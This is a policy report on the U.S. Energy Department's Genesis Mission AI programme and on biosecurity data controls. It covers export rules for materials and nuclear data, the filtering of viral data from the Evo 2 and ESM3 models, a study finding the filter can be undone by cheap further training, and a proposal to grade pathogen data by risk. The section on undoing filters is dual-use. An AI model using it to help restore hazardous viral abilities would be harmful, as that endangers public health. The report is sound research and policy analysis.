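The Department of Energy offered $293 million for research in March 2026 and received more than 5,000 submissions. In July it chose 278 projects, of which universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Most of the projects are small, with first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. That is enough to show whether AI helps with one piece of research but not to train a large model.

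In October, the Department of Energy announced twelve larger awards worth a total of $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). (The department now calls AI "Super Intelligence.") One award will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. On the anniversary, the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) put the total at 297 projects across 369 institutions, with $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners.

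Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, by far the largest project. It is to receive $60 million over three years, four times the advertised maximum for a second-phase award, but the department had not yet negotiated the award when it announced the project. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) lists partners including Sandia, Nvidia, Westinghouse and several reactor start-ups. They want to use AI to design, license, build and run reactors, to help make nuclear fuel and to manage old nuclear documents. They hope to halve construction times and operating costs.

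The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would handle the security challenges through "a separate mechanism", according to Department of Energy slides on the March funding. A week after the order, the NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas on developing AI with classified data and on preparing data for training, with answers due by 23 January 2026. The agency's *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025) mentions speeding up nuclear weapons development as one aim. The request for information doesn't commit anyone to anything, but the agency evidently wants more than Chandler.

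The programme therefore has at least three tracks, and the third column below describes an open model that the department announced in August.

| | Funded projects | NNSA's security work | Genesis-Science-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data? | Unclassified | Some of it classified | Contributions that pass a review |
| Which model? | Many, mostly in small trials | Not announced | A new model trained with a private company |
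| Where are the weights? | Depends on the award | Presumably in an enclave | Free to download |
| Who may query it? | The project team, and others if it shares the model | Presumably cleared staff | Anyone |

### The rules that researchers actually sign

The most detailed public rules are in the contracts for universities and companies, which the Department of Energy posted in July as *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). The research must be unclassified and suitable for public release. Foreign organisations need a waiver to take part, the work must happen in the United States, and the department checks the main researchers for ties to foreign governments. It can restrict access to data or end the project if it finds a serious risk.

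The contracts require close checks on people but leave checks on the data mostly to the recipient, who is responsible for obeying the export rules and must report any violation immediately. A professor who trains a model on alloy measurements would have to decide whether the model's weights count as controlled technology, and specialist lawyers disagree about that.

Another clause covers results that might be secret. A recipient who produces new information on nuclear energy, or on making or using special nuclear material, must send it to the department by registered mail for a classification review. The recipient must then restrict access until the department clears it. If the department doesn't answer within 90 days of receiving it, the contract no longer requires any restriction, though the Atomic Energy Act presumably still applies.

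This might work for a report. But a reactor model can produce new information every time someone asks it a question, and researchers won't send every answer to Maryland for review. If they send the weights instead, the reviewers will have to search billions of numbers for a secret before a deadline. The clause still cites a 1995 executive order on classification that Obama replaced in 2009, so the lawyers probably copied the clause from older contracts without considering models.

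Guidance on data management is the nearest thing to a published data policy. The Department of Energy wants each project to keep a data plan and to describe its datasets on standard "data cards" that both people and machines can read. In further advice, the department says researchers should consult their own institutions about export control and security before releasing anything. This is reasonable for a paper or a spreadsheet. But the rules on who may use a dataset can change during its life, as the guidance notes, and updating the card will not change a model already trained on it. It would help if each card stated whether training on the data is allowed and what restrictions would apply to the resulting model.

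### An open model trained on laboratory work

On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of open-weight models for science. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee AI, an American company that specialises in open models. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the Mission's director, called the model "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories" in the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*.

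The model will train in reconstructions of real research projects, with the original code, data, logs, partial results and failures. Materials science is among the first subjects. The failures are useful because scientists rarely publish them, so a model trained only on papers has mostly seen examples of what worked. Because they are rarely published, failures can also be the most sensitive part of an archive.

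When the department runs the model, it will restrict the model to approved tools, log its actions and have people approve decisions about safety and security. These controls will not apply to anyone who downloads the weights, so the review of the training data is the only safeguard that covers every copy.

According to the Department of Energy's data contribution portal (2026), contributions go through five checks, including one called "rights and handling". Applicants initially send only a description of their data, so the first decisions depend on how well they describe it. For the first round of pretraining data, applications closed on 14 August and selected contributors had to deliver by 28 August. Two weeks is plenty of time to check a collection of published manuals, but very little for a large archive of unpublished laboratory work. The department could check further after delivery,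 and it should, because it can't recall the model's weights later.

### Why materials data is hard to sort

The department often cannot separate civilian data from military data, because the same data can serve both purposes. In materials science, for example, an alloy's strength at high temperature is the same whether the part goes into a power station or a fighter jet. A light, stiff composite suits both an airliner and a missile. Even energetic materials (explosives and propellants) have civilian uses in mining and space launch. The department's slides describe the goal as finding materials "for defense and industry".

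A materials model typically learns to predict a property from what a material contains and how someone made it:

*p* = *f*(*c*, *h*)

Here *c* is the composition, *h* is the processing history, such as heating and cooling, and *p* is the property, such as strength. To design a material, a program tries a huge number of combinations of *c* and *h* and keeps those for which the predicted *p* exceeds a target. One of the national challenges is to design materials this way, starting from the desired performance, and to cut development from decades to months. The user enters the target as a number, and no one can tell from that number whether the user is designing a turbine or a warhead casing.

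Much materials data is already public. The National Academies list the Materials Data Facility, where researchers publish their datasets, among the department's open repositories. The department also funds the Materials Project, which publishes calculated properties of inorganic compounds for free. Google DeepMind used data of this kind to train GNoME, which in 2023 predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Some chemists replied that few of the predictions were both new and useful.

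AI has also produced more practical results. The National Academies cite a Microsoft project that screened more than 30 million hypothetical compounds and found battery materials that might reduce lithium use by up to 70%. Other researchers used AI to find candidate alloys that need less of scarce rare-earth elements. The screening would have taken years by older methods, so AI is a real help in deciding what to test. These results are weaker evidence about finished products, because a promising compound can still be too expensive, too brittle or impossible to make in bulk.

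Public databases of calculated crystals also cover composition much better than processing. The properties of a real alloy depend heavily on how a factory heats, rolls and cools it, and companies and weapons laboratories tend to keep records of those steps private. This gap in public data is the main reason to expect government data to improve a model.

It is also roughly where the export rules begin. The EAR's control list includes certain alloys and fibres that exceed set levels of strength or stiffness, while ITAR covers many military explosives and propellants. Under the EAR, information counts as "required" for a controlled item only if it is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. A brochure stating an alloy's strength would rarely meet this test, but a description of the heat treatment that produces the strength might. The most valuable column for training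 a model, *h*, would then also be the one most likely to need a licence.

Even a few restricted measurements may also matter a lot, because models usually predict well within the range of their data and badly outside it. If a public dataset has 10,000 ordinary alloys and a laboratory has 50 exceptional ones, those 50 might greatly improve predictions for exceptional alloys and hardly affect the rest. It may therefore make sense for the department to train an open model on the ordinary alloys, which is what most civilian users need, and keep a second model, trained on both sets, in an enclave. The open model would serve some civilian users poorly, such as makers of jet engines, and they would need access to the second. A skilled user could still reach a controlled material with the open model, but would have to do experiments as well.

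The department already has to use automated classifiers to check each dataset in its open repositories for export restrictions, according to the National Academies. Checking one dataset at a time will miss problems that arise only when datasets are combined. One laboratory's file might list the compositions and strengths of some alloys, and another's might list the heat treatments for the same alloys under the same sample numbers. Each file could pass on its own, but a model trained on both would learn which heat treatment goes with which composition and strength.

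Keeping a model private doesn't exempt it from the rules either. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that software it has not released as open source is export-controlled technical data. If the same applies to weights, sharing a private model with a foreign colleague creates licensing work, while a published model is largely free of the EAR. The rules therefore give laboratories some incentive to publish models, even though publication can't be reversed.

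### Reactor documents: a much easier case

Atomic Canyon, a California start-up, trained its FERMI models on about 53 million pages of nuclear documents, using Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The pages came from the public library of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The models are used for search, not for writing answers. They help a search program match a question with relevant passages, even when an engineer's word for a valve differs from the one in a forty-year-old safety report.

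Here the data is public, the model only helps people find it, and users can check the original document. Atomic Canyon has also released FERMI models for anyone to download, which seems fine, since users learn little from them that isn't already in the library.

The size of a nuclear archive is therefore a poor guide to its danger. Another of the Mission's challenges, Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data, is to digitise eight decades of nuclear research and make it searchable. According to the department's slides, the sources are both classified and unclassified, and include notes, reports and images from nuclear tests. The search method could be much the same as Atomic Canyon's, but the archive would need an enclave and permissions for each document. A search model trained on the classified documents would also need protection, because it would have learned which classified terms belong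 together.

Prometheus probably falls between the two. Its partners have their own old documents and unpublished reactor designs, and Part 810 may cover much of this material. The partners are also competitors, and Westinghouse will not want a shared model to reveal its designs to a start-up. They may therefore separate their data more carefully to protect commercial secrets than they would to comply with the export rules.

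### The argument for speed and scale

The National Academies make the strongest case for moving fast. If a foreign supplier cuts off a material that the military needs, the laboratories have to find and test a substitute quickly, and the usual trial and error can take years. The Academies argue that foundation models combined with simulations could reduce this to days in some cases. They also worry about losing expertise when scientists retire. Often one scientist understands a component better than anyone else, and when that person leaves, a hard drive of data and code may be all that remains. A model could help new staff make sense of it.

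Scale matters because the department's data is scattered across repositories that use different formats and mostly hold final results, without the intermediate simulations or notes needed to interpret them. The National Academies recommend large shared data facilities, both classified and unclassified. Gil has similar ambitions, and describes the planned network of computers and AI agents as "an internet of science" in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). In June the department also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). A model trained on controlled data would be awkward to share, even with such a close ally.

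These are good arguments for organising the data and giving scientists better tools, but neither requires a public model. A substitute alloy is just as useful to the military if scientists find it using a model kept inside a secure enclave.

Careful review also wouldn't necessarily slow the work much. Gil said in November that "a huge amount of effort" is still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Someone has to open, clean and label every dataset anyway, and that person could flag sensitive material at the same time. Money is a more obvious constraint. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million. Reviewers are easy to cut when money is short, because the loss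 goes unnoticed until sensitive data leaks.

### Weak partners and dual-use research

CSIS worries most about the Mission's partners. As the weapons laboratories improve their defences, hackers have more reason to attack a university or company that holds some of the same data. CSIS notes that a Chinese-linked group, Silk Typhoon, has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take sensitive data from valuable targets. If each of the Mission's 369 institutions had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁹, or about 98%. The department should therefore assume that at least one partner will be breached, and give each one only the data its project needs.

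CSIS also fears that the government could mistake commercial spying for an attack on nuclear systems. A hacker seeking only a company's AI model might break into a computer close to weapons work, and officials might respond much more harshly than they would to ordinary theft. This seems less likely than a plain data breach, but it is a reason to keep commercial AI projects on separate machines from anything nuclear.

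CSIS recommends strict identity checks for anyone using the shared science cloud, and wants the most sensitive data to stay at the laboratories. The department seems to be moving in this direction. Its slides show secure enclaves and access controls in the design, and in March a group of its experts was still working out how to vet users. The slides do not list which datasets would have to stay in the enclaves.

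Sokhansanj and Arnold are more concerned with research that is dangerous but not secret. They propose that the government use the Mission as an occasion to update its oversight of dual-use research, which could do either good or serious harm. In May 2025, another executive order had directed the White House science office to replace the policy on risky pathogen research and revise the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Several of these updates were unfinished when Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in December. They argue that a platform combining biological data, powerful models and robotic laboratories makes the updates more urgent, and they see similar problems in nuclear science and advanced materials.

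The proposal is sensible because the Mission's existing safeguards mostly protect secrets and restrict foreigners' access. An American team with an unclassified biology project could comply with every security clause in the sample contracts and still do something reckless. Grading the data by risk, as some biologists have proposed for pathogens, would address part of this problem.

Sokhansanj and Arnold acknowledge a difficulty with enforcement. The government can set conditions on research it pays for, but a private company might take a federal model and run experiments with its own money. The Energy Department could close some of this gap by making dual-use review a condition of using the platform, whoever pays for the laboratory work, and suspending the account of any company that refused. It could put the same condition in the licence for an open model like Genesis-Science-1, but it would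 have no account to suspend and might never learn who was using the model.

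## Evo 2 and ESM3: biological models trained without viral data

Evo 2 and ESM3, two well-known biological models, were trained without viral data. The data was already public, but the developers worried that an open model trained on it could help someone design a dangerous virus. They would have little control over the models once anyone could download the weights, so they limited what the models learned in training.

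### What a genome model and a protein model learn

A genome is a long string of four chemical letters: A, C, G and T. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute built with NVIDIA and several universities, trained on about nine trillion of these letters. It learns by predicting the next letter in a sequence, and to do better than chance it has to find regularities, which The New York Times (2026) likens to rules of grammar. Biologists know only some of these rules.

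The model can often recognise harmful mutations even though its training data doesn't label which sequences work. It learns which letters in a sequence stay the same across many related species, and a change to one of those letters is probably harmful because organisms with the change tended to die out. On BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 distinguished harmless from potentially harmful mutations with more than 90% accuracy.

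Proteins are chains of amino acids. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learns by filling in hidden parts of a protein. It trains on proteins' shapes and functions as well as their sequences. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* paper, the model designed a working fluorescent protein, like those that make some jellyfish glow, whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

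A common test of both kinds of model is to predict the effects of mutations. For a protein, the score of a mutation is

*s* = ln *p*(new) − ln *p*(original)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each amino acid at that position. If the model gives the original 40% and the replacement 2%, the score is about −3, so the change is probably bad for the protein. Researchers rank many mutations by score and compare the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

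### What each team removed

The Evo 2 team excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi), according to NVIDIA. The team kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. It released the model in February 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, and anyone can download the weights, training code and filtered dataset. The larger of the two main versions has 40 billion weights.

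EvolutionaryScale released a version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion weights, but did not release the weights of the largest version, which has 98 billion. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that before training the open model, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on the US list of select agents and toxins, which are pathogens and poisons under special federal controls. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences, less than 1% of the total. The company also deleted about 14% of the keywords that describe a protein's function, so that users could not ask for proteins associated with viruses or toxins.

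### How much ability the models lost

EvolutionaryScale trained a second model with the same amount of computing and no filter, and compared the two.

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins (accuracy from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

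A correlation of 0.17 is about what researchers get from a standard table of common amino acid substitutions, which contains no information about any particular protein. The filter therefore removed nearly everything the model would have learned about how these viral proteins evolve. It harmed predictions of their shape much less, perhaps because viral proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins.

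The results for Evo 2 sound more dramatic. ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on certain tasks involving the excluded viruses. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from these viruses, the results were "effectively random". BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* also describes the output as random DNA.

These results are among the best evidence that particular training data gives a model particular abilities. Researchers usually struggle to trace an ability to its source because models tend to differ in size, design and training as well as in data. The two ESM3 models differed mainly in whether their data was filtered, and only the viral scores fell much. If the filter had made the model worse overall, the other scores would have fallen too.

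The evidence that excluding viral data caused poor performance on viruses is weaker for Evo 2, because nobody has trained an unfiltered version to compare it with. That would be expensive, since the original took several months to train on more than 2,000 processors. Some of the poor performance could have another cause. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compares 41 sets of measurements on viral proteins with 33 on proteins from cells. ESM-2, an older protein model whose training data included viruses, did systematically worse on the viral ones. An unfiltered Evo 2 might also have performed poorly on viruses, although the viral sequences it generated would probably have been better than random.

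Models can also gain some ability with viruses from other data, so filtering out viral data removes the most direct source of that ability but may not remove every source. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes a model built on the filtered ESM3, which researchers improved using only human proteins and the help of other protein models. To their surprise, its predictions improved more for viral proteins than for other nonhuman ones.

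### What further training did to Evo 2

Researchers later trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had withheld. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not trained on and at a related prediction task. Bloomfield and colleagues, who include some of these researchers, use the result to argue for grading pathogen data by risk.

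The result shows that the filter's effect is not permanent, but not how much of the missing ability came back. A rise in score from 10 to 20 would be a nearly full recovery if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 21, but only a slight one if it would have scored 60. To find out, researchers needed to compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

### The October 2026 study of protein models

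Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such twins. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used the design of ESM-2 and trained 23 models from scratch, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Every model trained for the same number of steps, and models of the same size differed only in their data. Some trained on the full set of about 49.5 million sequences, and the others on versions from which the team had removed one of the following:

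| What the filter removed | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |

The second filter is close to Evo 2's. The team trained the largest models only on the full data and with the two broadest filters. Removing all viruses had these effects on viral proteins:

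| Model size (weights) | Increase in loss | Change in correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | No clear change |
| 35 million | 0.019 | No clear change |
| 150 million | 0.074 | No clear change |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A 0.173 increase in the loss means the typical probability the model gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 16%, since *e*^−0.173 is about 0.84. On other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. The largest filtered model also became worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, while its predictions for other proteins improved slightly.

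The filter reduced performance on viruses more in larger models because they would otherwise have learned more. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement that came with size. This is close to ideal for a developer, because a larger filtered model is more useful for most biology but falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size on viruses.

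When the team removed only some virus families from the training data of 650-million-parameter models, the loss in performance was mostly limited to those families. This is stronger evidence than the ESM3 comparison that a model needs data on a kind of virus to perform well on it, because the other viruses remained in the training data.

However, the average effect was spread very unevenly across virus families. In the largest model, about 78% of the increase in loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. Removing the data made little difference for viruses on which the unfiltered model already performed poorly. Other protein models perform better than ESM-2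 on viruses, so filtering might reduce their performance more.

The team had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance, though a steady trend across five sizes makes that less likely. The team also stopped training after 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000. In the two largest sizes, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training ended, so the results may understate the effect of a filter on a fully trained model.

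### Undoing the filter for less than $80

Further training on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. At the same prices, it would cost about $15 for the model with 650 million weights and $1 to $1.50 for the one with 150 million.

The cost therefore rises with size, but so does the cost of training the model in the first place. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the original training of the largest model took about

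6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations,

and undoing the filter took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or about 0.4% of that. If the trend continued, a model ten times larger might cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars to restore. That could discourage a bored student but not a group with any funding.

Larger text models also lose more when developers filter their data. An earlier study of GPT-2 models had suggested that larger models would need a smaller share of training to undo a filter, but here they needed a larger share.

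Restoring the viral ability made the models slightly worse on other proteins, but not by enough to deter anyone trying to misuse them. In models with 650 million weights, the loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, while a gap of about 0.4 closed on the worst-affected viruses.

The estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. That matters little for viral proteins, since most of the relevant data is public, but it could matter a great deal for data that a government keeps in an enclave. They also leave out the skill needed to retrain a model. A filter still stops people who can't retrain a model, and they presumably far outnumber those who can. The team did not release its models, its filtered data or its code for the further training, to avoid making retraining easier.

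All of these tests measure predictions about viruses, and nobody has worked out how much a higher correlation increases the danger. Someone with a fully restored model would still have to make a virus in a laboratory, so a large fall in a filtered model's scores does not show that the filter has made anyone much safer.

### The cost to vaccine and surveillance research

People trying to stop human viruses have the greatest need for a model that works well on them. EvolutionaryScale itself cites the work of the vaccine company BioNTech and the AI company InstaDeep, which fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on coronavirus proteins to find worrying variants. EvolutionaryScale says the model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* similarly concludes that ESM-2 can help scientists understand new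 viral pathogens. ESM-2's training data included the coronavirus spike protein, which a filter like ESM3's would have removed.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) makes a broader case against filtering. Developers cannot identify in advance the few data points that would teach a model to predict, for example, how to make a virus more harmful. The same data might also help it predict whether a viral vector (a modified virus that carries a vaccine into cells) is safe. Developers therefore have to exclude large amounts of data. The report considers this impractical and more likely to hinder research, because the best models depend on all available data.

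The October study supports only part of this argument. Its filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, so a model does not need viral data to be good at the rest of biology. The Academies were right, however, that a filter cannot separate the beneficial uses of viral data from the harmful ones. A vaccine designer and an attacker both want to know which mutations a virus can tolerate, and filtering removes the model's ability to predict this for either.

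The developers accepted this drawback mainly because they wanted to release their models openly. EvolutionaryScale argues that sharing research and code speeds up science and helps people understand the risks, and it cites many discoveries other scientists made with its earlier open models. It called the filter a precaution, and the outside scientists who reviewed ESM3 before its release unanimously judged that the benefits greatly outweighed the potential risks. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* quotes NVIDIA's Anthony Costa on the value of giving Evo 2 to scientists around the world. The Evo 2 team excluded the viruses so that an open model would not spread the ability to design ones that cause human disease. A company that keeps its weights private can instead block certain requests, as Google DeepMind does for some viral proteins on the public website for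 its protein model, AlphaFold 3.

Unlike Evo 2 and ESM3, *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, was trained on viral data. Its developers judged the risk to be low, arguing that the 0.2% of viruses in their data that infect humans probably had little influence on the model. The October study gives some reason to doubt that argument. In models with 650 million weights, removing the families that infect humans, 0.11% of the sequences, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing more than forty times as much data raised it by 0.161. The comparison is rough because the two models work differently, but a small share of the data can clearly have a large effect.

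A filter may do little harm to a well-equipped vaccine laboratory, because the laboratory can undo it as easily as an attacker can. In the October study, the restored model did about as well as the unfiltered one, even after both had extra training on laboratory measurements. Smaller public health teams without AI specialists would lose more, especially early in an outbreak, when they would have little time to retrain a model. The withheld data is currently open to everyone, but if it were available only to approved laboratories, only they could restore the model.

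## A proposal to grade pathogen data by risk

Anyone who has the withheld data can easily undo a filter, so some of the researchers who retrained Evo 2 also want to control the data. They would sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), from 0 to 4, by how much each kind could add to dangerous AI abilities. Access would become harder at each level. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels in a workshop paper from February 2026. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science the same month, makes the case more briefly.

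Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. But according to the abstract in Science, they endorsed an earlier, broader appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology, which included a call for controls on data. The levels have much less formal support.

### The five levels

| Level | What a model might learn from the data | Main control on access |
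|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | The provider manages access and keeps logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive or escape detection | The provider also verifies who the user is |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness and resist immunity or medicines | Someone must also approve the particular use |
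| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | The provider also screens users in advance |

Almost all biological data would stay at level 0. A newly sequenced cold virus would be at level 1, because a genome alone reveals little about how the virus behaves. The higher levels would mostly be for functional data, which links a virus's genes or proteins to measured traits, such as how well the virus evades antibodies.

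The name resembles that of the biosafety levels, which set laboratory precautions, but the two scales are unrelated, and level 3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory. Levels 1 to 4 cover only viruses, presumably because the proposal is mainly about pandemics. Data on bacteria and toxins would stay at level 0, even if the bacteria or toxins are under special federal controls.

Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary, and the definitions need work. Each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, but the same paper criticises older US research rules for asking scientists to apply that phrase, because it is vague and people apply it differently. To address this, the paper proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose experts would turn the levels into specific lists of virus families, kinds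 of data and quantities.

Under this scheme, a scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The scientist could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the deadline and the right to appeal because scientists seeking human genetic data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have waited months for decisions that are hard to challenge. The rules would also apply to private companies, whereas many US rules on risky biology cover only institutions that take federal money.

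### Bringing the code to the data

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a kind of enclave in which they can analyse data but not take it away. Suppose a vaccine team wants to train a model to predict which antibodies will still work against new variants of a virus. The work might go like this:

1. The team names its members and its purpose, and signs an agreement on how it will use the data.
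2. It sends its code to the environment, which accepts no incoming internet connections.
3. The code trains the model on the environment's own computers, which log every job.
4. A reviewer checks the results for private information and for anything hazardous before they leave.

The team could take home a ranking of antibodies. But if it had trained the model on the most hazardous data, the weights would have to stay in the environment, and the team would have to return there to run new queries. The paper also mentions safety tests before a model leaves, so some models trained on less hazardous data could presumably leave.

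Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. But a typical health study produces a few tables that a reviewer can read in an afternoon. A biological model might produce thousands of protein sequences, and the reviewer would have to judge whether any of them was dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the existing environments have also not had to handle large AI training runs. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform with enough computing power, since small laboratories could not afford their own.

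### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The US government has tried to restrict access to virology results before. In 2011 two research teams, one in Rotterdam and one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers on the spread of H5N1 bird flu between mammals to Science and Nature. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The government started looking for a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

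It did not find one in time. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, a group of mostly flu experts concluded that national and international law was too complex for anyone to set up such a system quickly enough. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US board considered revised versions and voted unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 to publish the Rotterdam one. Both had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had required the Rotterdam team to get an export licence before sending its paper to the journal, and granted one in April.

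The dispute is a good argument for setting up a system for restricted access before it is needed. The board had to judge finished papers while the government was still working out how to share them. Under the BDL proposal, scientists would know their data's level before the first experiment, and a trusted research environment would already exist. Restricting a dataset is also easier than restricting a paper, because the scientists can still publish their findings. But the legal problem that prevented restricted access in 2012 would remain. A flu researcher in Vietnam or Egypt may urgently need data held in an American environment, and someone would have to decide whether export rules allow access.

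### Data that is already public

The proposal covers only newly created data, since nobody can take back what thousands of people have already downloaded. One objection is that existing viral sequences would remain public, so new restrictions at level 1 would do little to stop someone from training a model like Evo 2 on the sequences its developers left out.

The objection is much weaker for functional data. Restricting the next thousand sequences of some kind changes almost nothing if the public already has a million, but restricting the next fifty sets of measurements could make a large difference if it has only five good ones. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of part of the National Academies' report, describes well-curated datasets as scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The measurements that a future model would need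 may therefore not exist yet. Some do, however. Maiwald and colleagues tested their models on 31 public sets of measurements on viral proteins, which the proposal would not remove.

It would make sense to concentrate on levels 3 and 4 and leave level 1 almost alone. Logging every download of a plant virus genome would annoy many scientists for very little benefit.

### Do abilities follow the data?

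Bloomfield and colleagues say openly that the scheme assumes a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data. In particular, they assume that functional data matters most, because cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict from a genome alone how a virus will spread or how ill it will make people. If they are right, restricting a small amount of data would hold back the most worrying abilities. But if a model can learn the same things from enough plain sequences, the restrictions at levels 3 and 4 would achieve much less.

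Some evidence already counts against the assumption. The workshop paper notes that several models predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus functions and reproduces, from sequences without functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels would need to be revised if models can generalise well enough from sequences alone.

The October 2026 study supports part of the assumption, because filtering out data on some virus families mostly harmed predictions about those families. Maiwald and colleagues call their findings encouraging for controls on data. Two of them, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the BDL proposal, though most of the team did not.

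Less encouragingly, the study also found that extra training can undo part of the effect of filtering. The team gave its largest filtered model extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which would be level 0 data. Its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any extra training. Adding measurements on viral proteins closed 82% of the gap, so most of the improvement was available from data that nobody proposes to restrict. On a separate set of tests, non-viral measurements closed only 33% of the gap, and an unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed ahead, so the viral data still mattered.

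This evidence doesn't settle whether functional data matters more than sequences, because the filters removed sequences. Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of a model on the same viral sequences, adding functional data for only some of them, and comparing what they can do. They could use viruses that infect only bacteria to avoid building a hazardous model. The assumption that functional data matters more seems safer for traits such as spread between animals, which depend on many things besides one protein, than for the behaviour of a single protein. That would be a reason to start with a narrow level 4 and add to the lower levels only as evidence comes in.

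### Would the rules have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic, applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates. The WHO did not declare a pandemic until March. Much of the functional data from those weeks might have been classed as level 3 or 4.

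Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. The essay praises the proposal but doubts that this exemption would work fast enough. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide whether an unfamiliar virus was serious enough to qualify before anyone knew how far it would spread, and the panel might not have met yet.

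The genome itself would probably have caused little delay, because it would have been at level 1, where a well-run system might need only a quick registration. The vaccine companies could have started from it. The functional data, which helped scientists understand the virus and later follow its variants, would have been delayed. Approved laboratories could have kept working with that data inside a trusted research environment, but many of the people who contributed in 2020 had not worked on coronaviruses before and would not have had approval.

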